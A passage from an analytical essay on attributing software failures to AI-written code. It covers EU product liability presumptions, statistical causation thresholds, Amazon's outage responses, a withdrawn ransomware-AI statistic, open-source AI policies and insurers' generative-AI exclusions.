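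The rule also produces all-or-nothing results. Suppose 1,000 people suffer a harm after exposure, and the excess fraction is accurate. At a ratio of 1.9, about 474 of the harms are extra, but nobody receives compensation. At 2.1, about 524 are extra, and all 1,000 people receive it.

Code of unknown authorship raises a further difficulty. In a drug case, the court usually knows that the patient took the drug. With code, somebody may know only that AI wrote a certain share, p, of similar changes. Under the same assumptions, the risk ratio then has to exceed this threshold:

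required risk ratio = 1 + 1/p

If AI wrote half of the changes, the AI failure rate has to be more than 3 times the human rate. Suppose 5,000 human changes fail 1% of the time and 5,000 AI changes fail 3% of the time. That gives 50 human failures and 150 AI failures, of which 100 are extra, so half of the 200 failures would not have happened without AI. If AI wrote only 30% of the changes, the ratio would have to exceed 4.3. Few measured differences between AI and human code are that large, so statistics alone will rarely win a case when nobody knows who wrote the code.

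### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, gives injured consumers another way to claim compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May slightly changed the original cut-off). The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

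The new directive expressly treats software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or that it didn't meet safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

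A claimant can get a presumption of causation in two ways. The first applies when the product is known to be defective and the damage is the kind that such a defect typically causes. The second applies when proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, depending on what is in dispute. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

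Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the online shop couldn't recover its lost orders. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Leaks aren't covered, so if the directive had applied to the Tea app, the women whose photos leaked could not have claimed for the exposure alone, although data protection law is a separate route.

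### A breach with no known author

Suppose a company starts selling a photo-storage app in Spain in January 2027. In March, an intruder breaks in and deletes a customer's family photographs. Engineers find that the app did not check who was requesting a file, and trace the omission to a single commit. The commit names a developer and has no AI trailer. The code is too short for a watermark or detector to help determine whether an AI wrote it.

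The customer's claim can still go ahead:

1. **Damage.** The intruder destroyed private data, which the directive covers.
2. **Defect.** People are entitled to expect that strangers can't delete their photographs, so the missing check is strong evidence of a defect.
3. **Causation.** Nobody kept the access logs, so the customer can't prove that the intruder used this flaw. But deleted files are typical of a missing access check, so the court should presume the link.

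The company could rebut the presumption with evidence that the intruder stole the customer's password instead. A court may reduce the company's liability if the customer was also at fault, but not merely because a criminal also contributed to the damage.

None of these steps depends on who wrote the code. The company would gain nothing by showing that an AI assistant left out the check, or that an experienced developer could have made the same mistake, because the directive's test is how safe the app was, regardless of its author's skill. One defence does concern the state of knowledge, but it applies only to defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, and an ordinary test would have revealed the missing check.

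Authorship could matter after the customer has won, because the company has to show that the AI assistant wrote the relevant code before it can recover its money from the assistant's maker. The directive allows recovery from others who are liable for the same damage, including the manufacturer of a defective component. It does not expressly settle whether code that an assistant writes on request is a component supplied by the assistant's maker, and the contract between the two companies may limit any claim. The human baseline could also matter here, since the assistant's maker might argue that the company's own developers would have left out the check too.

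### The case for and against presumptions

The best argument for presumptions is that the defendant usually holds the records. A customer has no access to the app's commit history, prompts or server logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers of AI agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. A presumption gives companies a financial reason to keep these records, because they are often the only way to rebut it. Article 73 does less to encourage record-keeping. It forbids providers to alter a system in ways that could affect an investigation without first telling the authorities, but this preserves only existing records.

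The main argument against presumptions is that companies may pay for harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose that 100 customers of the photo app lose their pictures, 40 because of the missing check and 60 because intruders had their passwords. If the company has no logs, nobody can tell the two groups apart:

| Rule and records | Customers compensated | Customers the defect harmed |
|---|---|---|
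| Claimants must prove the link, no logs | 0 | 40 |
| Court presumes the link, no logs | 100 | 40 |
| Either rule, with complete logs | 40 | 40 |

Without logs, both rules give wrong results. The presumption gives more of them in this example, but it would give fewer if the missing check had caused most of the losses. Only the company could have kept the logs, so it seems fairer for the company to bear the risk of error when they are missing. That argument is weaker when even good logs could not have settled the question, for example because an intruder erased them.

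EU courts had accepted similar reasoning before the new directive. Mondaq's *Defective by design* cites *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from product groups with unusually high failure rates. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could treat such a device as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case, it allowed national courts to infer both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

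*Boston Scientific* does not stretch far enough to treat software as defective simply because AI wrote it. The pacemakers in a group shared a manufacturer and a design, while "AI-written code" covers the work of many models with very different flaw rates. A claim based on the case would be stronger against one version of an AI product with a known, recurring fault.

The directive also requires the European Commission to set up a public database of final judgments from national appeal courts and highest courts. The database should become a useful record of software that harmed people, but many of the judgments may not show whether AI wrote the code, because claimants can win without proving who wrote it.

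## What do attribution errors do to policy?

A court can often compensate a victim without finding out who wrote the faulty code, but some decisions that employers, project maintainers and insurers make after an incident depend on whether AI caused it. These groups can blame AI for a harm it didn't cause or overlook its role in one it did.

Suppose the online shop's owner wrongly blames the AI assistant for the crashed checkout and bans it. The shop still doesn't test its pages with foreign addresses, so the next developer may introduce the same fault without AI. The shop also loses the assistant's help with the work it did well.

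Overlooking the assistant's role could do more damage, because other shops use it too. A developer who forgets about missing postcodes breaks only a few pages, but an assistant may leave out the same check in thousands of shops. Each owner might fix their own page and blame an employee, and nobody would tell the assistant's maker. Regulators would also lack the confirmed cases they need to write a sensible rule.

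### How much proof is enough?

The amount of proof to ask for depends on what each error would cost. Let W be the cost of wrongly blaming AI, M the cost of missing its part, and p the probability that AI caused the harm. Acting against AI has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

p > W / (W + M)

The costs in this table are invented, and only the ratio within each row matters:

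| Decision | W: cost of acting if AI was not the cause | M: cost of not acting if it was | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator bans a popular coding assistant | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| A regulator asks the assistant's maker for records | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| An employer adds a second reviewer for AI-assisted changes | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| An insurer refuses a claim because AI caused the loss | 60 | 40 | 60% |

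A ban hurts everyone who uses the assistant successfully, so it needs strong evidence. A request for records takes little effort and might reveal a fault in thousands of programs. The employer risks wasting only some reviewing time. In the insurer's row, the claim is for $40,000. If the insurer wrongly refuses it, a court makes the insurer pay anyway, and the dispute adds $60,000 in legal costs and penalties.

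All of these thresholds can be rational, so people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about what to do. But each threshold reflects only the costs its decision-maker considers. If a wrongful refusal would also cost the customer $100,000 because the business has to close during the dispute, the insurer's threshold should be 80% from society's point of view.

### Amazon's response to the March outages

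*After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica on 10 March 2026, described how Amazon would respond to its run of outages. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the reported rule required senior approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had reportedly described the rule in an email, but Amazon denied that engineers needed this approval. Both accounts could be true if Treadwell planned the rule and the company never adopted it.

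Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a broader programme, based on internal documents that several outlets reported. It covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Comparing these measures with the disputed rule, and with a step that Amazon took after the AWS outage in December, shows which ones depend on attribution:

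| Measure | Did Amazon adopt it? | Must somebody know whether AI was used? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for access to live AWS systems | Yes | No |
| Extra approvals and documentation for critical retail systems | Reportedly, for 90 days | No |
| Automated reliability checks on those systems | Reportedly, for 90 days | No |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Reported, but Amazon denies it | Yes |

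In the one March incident that Amazon connected to an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated wiki. The sign-off rule would have applied only if the engineer had mentioned the tool. A rule requiring extra approval for every change to a critical system would have applied either way, although the reviewer might have trusted the same wiki. Correcting the wiki would have helped both people and AI tools.

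General measures have a drawback too, because they slow down safe changes as well as risky ones. Amazon can probably justify the delays for its checkout, since it reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March. The same delays would make less sense for a page that lists staff lunch menus.

General reviews are also inefficient for fixing a problem specific to AI. Amazon's briefing note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. If Amazon's tools often rely on outdated pages, reviewers will have to catch the resulting errors one by one until someone fixes the tools. Amazon would still need records of AI use to find out how often this happens.

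If outages became rarer during the 90 days, that alone wouldn't show that the programme worked. Four severe incidents in a week is probably unusual even for a company having a bad year, so the following weeks were likely to be calmer anyway. Amazon could have learned more by starting with half of the 335 systems, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* states as fact the disputed claim that Amazon introduced extra senior reviews for AI-assisted changes, and recommends that other businesses require such reviews where revenue, compliance or customers are at stake. That may be good advice for critical systems, but a change that could stop millions of orders should get a second review whether or not AI helped write it.

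### The withdrawn ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks to groups that use AI. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Its summary went further and stated that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of its authors were at MIT Sloan, a business school, and two at Safe Security, a security company.

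The researchers reached this figure by listing eight groups that they considered AI users, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74, and counting every attack by those groups. The total was 2,272, or 80.83% of the 2,811 attacks they recorded. They gave no evidence that AI played a part in each of these attacks.

The denominator also has a problem. A later table in the paper lists the original eight groups plus Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199), and the ten groups' attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The supposed total of recorded attacks therefore seems to leave out every other ransomware group. The researchers also describe all ten groups as associated with AI, which would make the share 100%.

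Some of the evidence about the groups was weak. For Akira, which made 314 of the attacks, the researchers cited a web page with a warning that the group was about to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but that warning can't show what Akira did in 2024. For FunkSec, they cited a more relevant source, a report by the security company Check Point linking the group to AI, but FunkSec made fewer than 3% of the attacks.

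Even proof that a gang uses AI wouldn't show that its attacks depend on AI. The gang might edit its ransom notes with a chatbot and still break in with stolen passwords, as it always has.

Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" these attacks and that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data". The technology site TechRadar ran the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. Both dropped the distinction between an attack that uses AI and an attack by a group that uses AI.

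Security researchers then strongly criticized the paper. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". Marcus Hutchins said he laughed at the title and laughed harder at the method. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper for revision. Siegel replied that its main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. The call for measurement is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure, which was given to two decimal places.

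MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from its article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, but kept advice such as automating security updates. This advice didn't depend on the 80% figure, because updates also protect against attackers who don't use AI. The figure could do harm if it led a company to buy special protection against AI attacks instead of, say, maintaining working backups.

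### Bans that maintainers can't check

Some open-source projects ban AI contributions even though nobody can reliably detect them. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 AI policies, 245 of them from GitHub's 2,000 most popular repositories. Of these policies, 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions and 83.3% permit or encourage it. Almost half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

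Maintainers mostly enforce these rules by judgement. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, accepts AI-assisted code, but its maintainers reject pull requests if they suspect the contributor hid AI use. Maintainers of rqlite, a database project, may close without comment anything that looks like "AI slop", or careless AI output. Some other projects ban repeat offenders. Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list of people whose contributions are bad and clearly AI-made, and other projects may use the list too.

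A low threshold of proof makes sense for closing a pull request, since a wrongly accused contributor can explain and try again. The public list needs much stronger evidence because a mistake could damage someone's reputation across many projects. Vitest, a testing tool, makes errors easy to correct by having maintainers label a suspicious pull request "maybe automated" and closing it after three days unless a real person responds.

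About two thirds of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code. This is more practical than a ban because a maintainer can check it by asking the contributor questions, whoever wrote the code. A contributor could still paste the questions into a chatbot. Although 27.8% of the policies forbid using AI in such conversations, violations are also hard to detect.

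Hora and colleagues studied what the policies require, not whether contributors comply. A fall in the number of signed AI commits after a ban wouldn't show that they comply, because contributors might have stopped using AI or only stopped admitting it.

### When attribution decides who pays

Insurers have started to make cover depend on whether generative AI caused the harm. New standard forms that took effect in January 2026 let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Insurers had asked for the forms, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

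One form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", such as libel, "arising out of" generative AI. The law firm Fenwick describes a broader exclusion that also applies to bodily injury and property damage. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use the forms. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that some insurers use "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover if AI use or development is involved.

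Suppose a small company installs heating controls, and a fault in its software starts a fire in a customer's workshop. The company's insurer pays if an employee wrote the faulty line, but may refuse under the broader exclusion if an AI assistant wrote it. That refusal could bankrupt the company, even though the fault and the fire are the same.

The reach of an exclusion depends largely on how courts interpret "arising out of". American courts often require only some causal connection, which is easier to show than but-for causation, but they also tend to read unclear exclusions in the customer's favour. An absolute exclusion could apply even if the assistant had only tidied up the file. Since most developers now use AI tools, such an exclusion could remove cover for a large share of software failures, including many that would have happened anyway.

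The insurers are understandably cautious, because they set prices from past losses and, as the comparative studies show, nobody has good figures for how often AI-assisted code causes harm. Santoro notes that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI claims. But an insurer that excludes AI losses will learn less about them. Fenwick compares AI losses with those from cyberattacks, which insurers first covered without meaning to, then excluded, and later covered under separate policies. If AI follows the same path, the gap in cover may be temporary.

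### Why openness can backfire

Counting flaws by their AI signatures penalises tools that sign their work. Suppose two tools each write 10,000 changes and introduce 100 flaws. The first signs 80% of its changes and the second signs 5%. A search for signatures would find 80 flaws from the first tool and five from the second, so the first would look 16 times as bad.

If the first tool's maker halved its flaws, the count would fall to 40, still eight times the other tool's. Removing the signature would hide the tool's involvement and bring the count to zero, with less effort than improving the tool.

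Claude Code tops the Vibe Security Radar's count mostly because it leaves a signature on its work, as the project's founder told Infosecurity Magazine. People can have good reasons for removing such signatures. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, accept AI-assisted code but tell contributors to delete AI co-author tags and take full ownership of every line. This policy makes clear who is responsible, but it also destroys evidence that an investigator might need.

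Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, studied 14,300 commits and found that those explicitly crediting an AI tool drew 23% more questions. The replies stayed neutral in tone, and the extra questions may be appropriate for risky changes. Credit was explicit in 80.5% of the commits connected with Claude but only 9.0% of those connected with Copilot, probably in part because Claude Code adds a credit line by default. Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for words such as "copilot", so the study can't show how many developers used AI without mentioning it.

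Colleagues may be getting used to AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, each randomly labeled as written by a junior or senior engineer, with or without AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on their ratings, although some reviewers may not have noticed it. Reviewers did rate the same code lower when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

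Butler and colleagues summarise an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated AI-assisted engineers 9% less competent. The penalty came from reviewers who didn't use AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code, so the two results are compatible.

Even if colleagues no longer mind, disclosing AI use may still lead to extra approval, a closed pull request or a refused insurance claim. In Europe, insurance could give companies a reason not to keep logs that liability law encourages them to keep. A company without logs may lose a product liability case because the court presumes a defect. But if its logs show that AI wrote the faulty line, its insurer may refuse to pay, whether or not the company wins the case.

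### Remedies and their drawbacks

Protected reporting would give companies less reason to hide AI's part in a failure. A regulator could accept confidential reports and promise not to use them against the company, much as American pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. But victims may need the same information in court. Lawmakers could protect the report but not the commits and logs behind it. This would be fairer to victims, though a company worried that its logs could be used against it might still keep as few as possible.

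A legal duty to record AI use would address that problem and remove the advantage that unsigned tools now have. But keeping records costs money, and prompts can contain trade secrets or personal data. The Linux kernel's experience suggests that a rule that relies on contributors' honesty may produce records that few people trust. Tools should therefore create the records automatically, starting with software whose failure could hurt people. Developers could still evade the duty by copying code from a chatbot.

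Regulators and employers can also base their rules on what the code does rather than whether AI helped write it. They could require a second reviewer and a realistic test for every payment page, which would give no one a reason to lie about using AI. Careful developers would face extra work even on code that has never caused trouble, and the rules wouldn't show whether AI makes failures more likely. Such rules would work best alongside records of AI use for at least a sample of changes.

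Anyone who publishes a count of AI-caused incidents should also publish an error rate. Siegel and colleagues could have drawn 50 attacks at random and looked for evidence of AI in each. If they had found none, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all the attacks had such evidence. The check could have missed some uses of AI, because criminals don't publish their methods and an attack can involve AI without leaving any sign of it. But it would have shown that little evidence supported the headline figure.

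Publishing rates as well as counts would also make comparisons between tools fairer. In the two-tool example, the first has 80 known flaws in 8,000 signed changes and the second has five in 500, so both have a rate of 1%. This comparison assumes that the signed changes are typical of each tool's work. If developers remove signatures mainly from their worst code, the measured rates will be too low, and the comparison will favor the tool whose users do this most.
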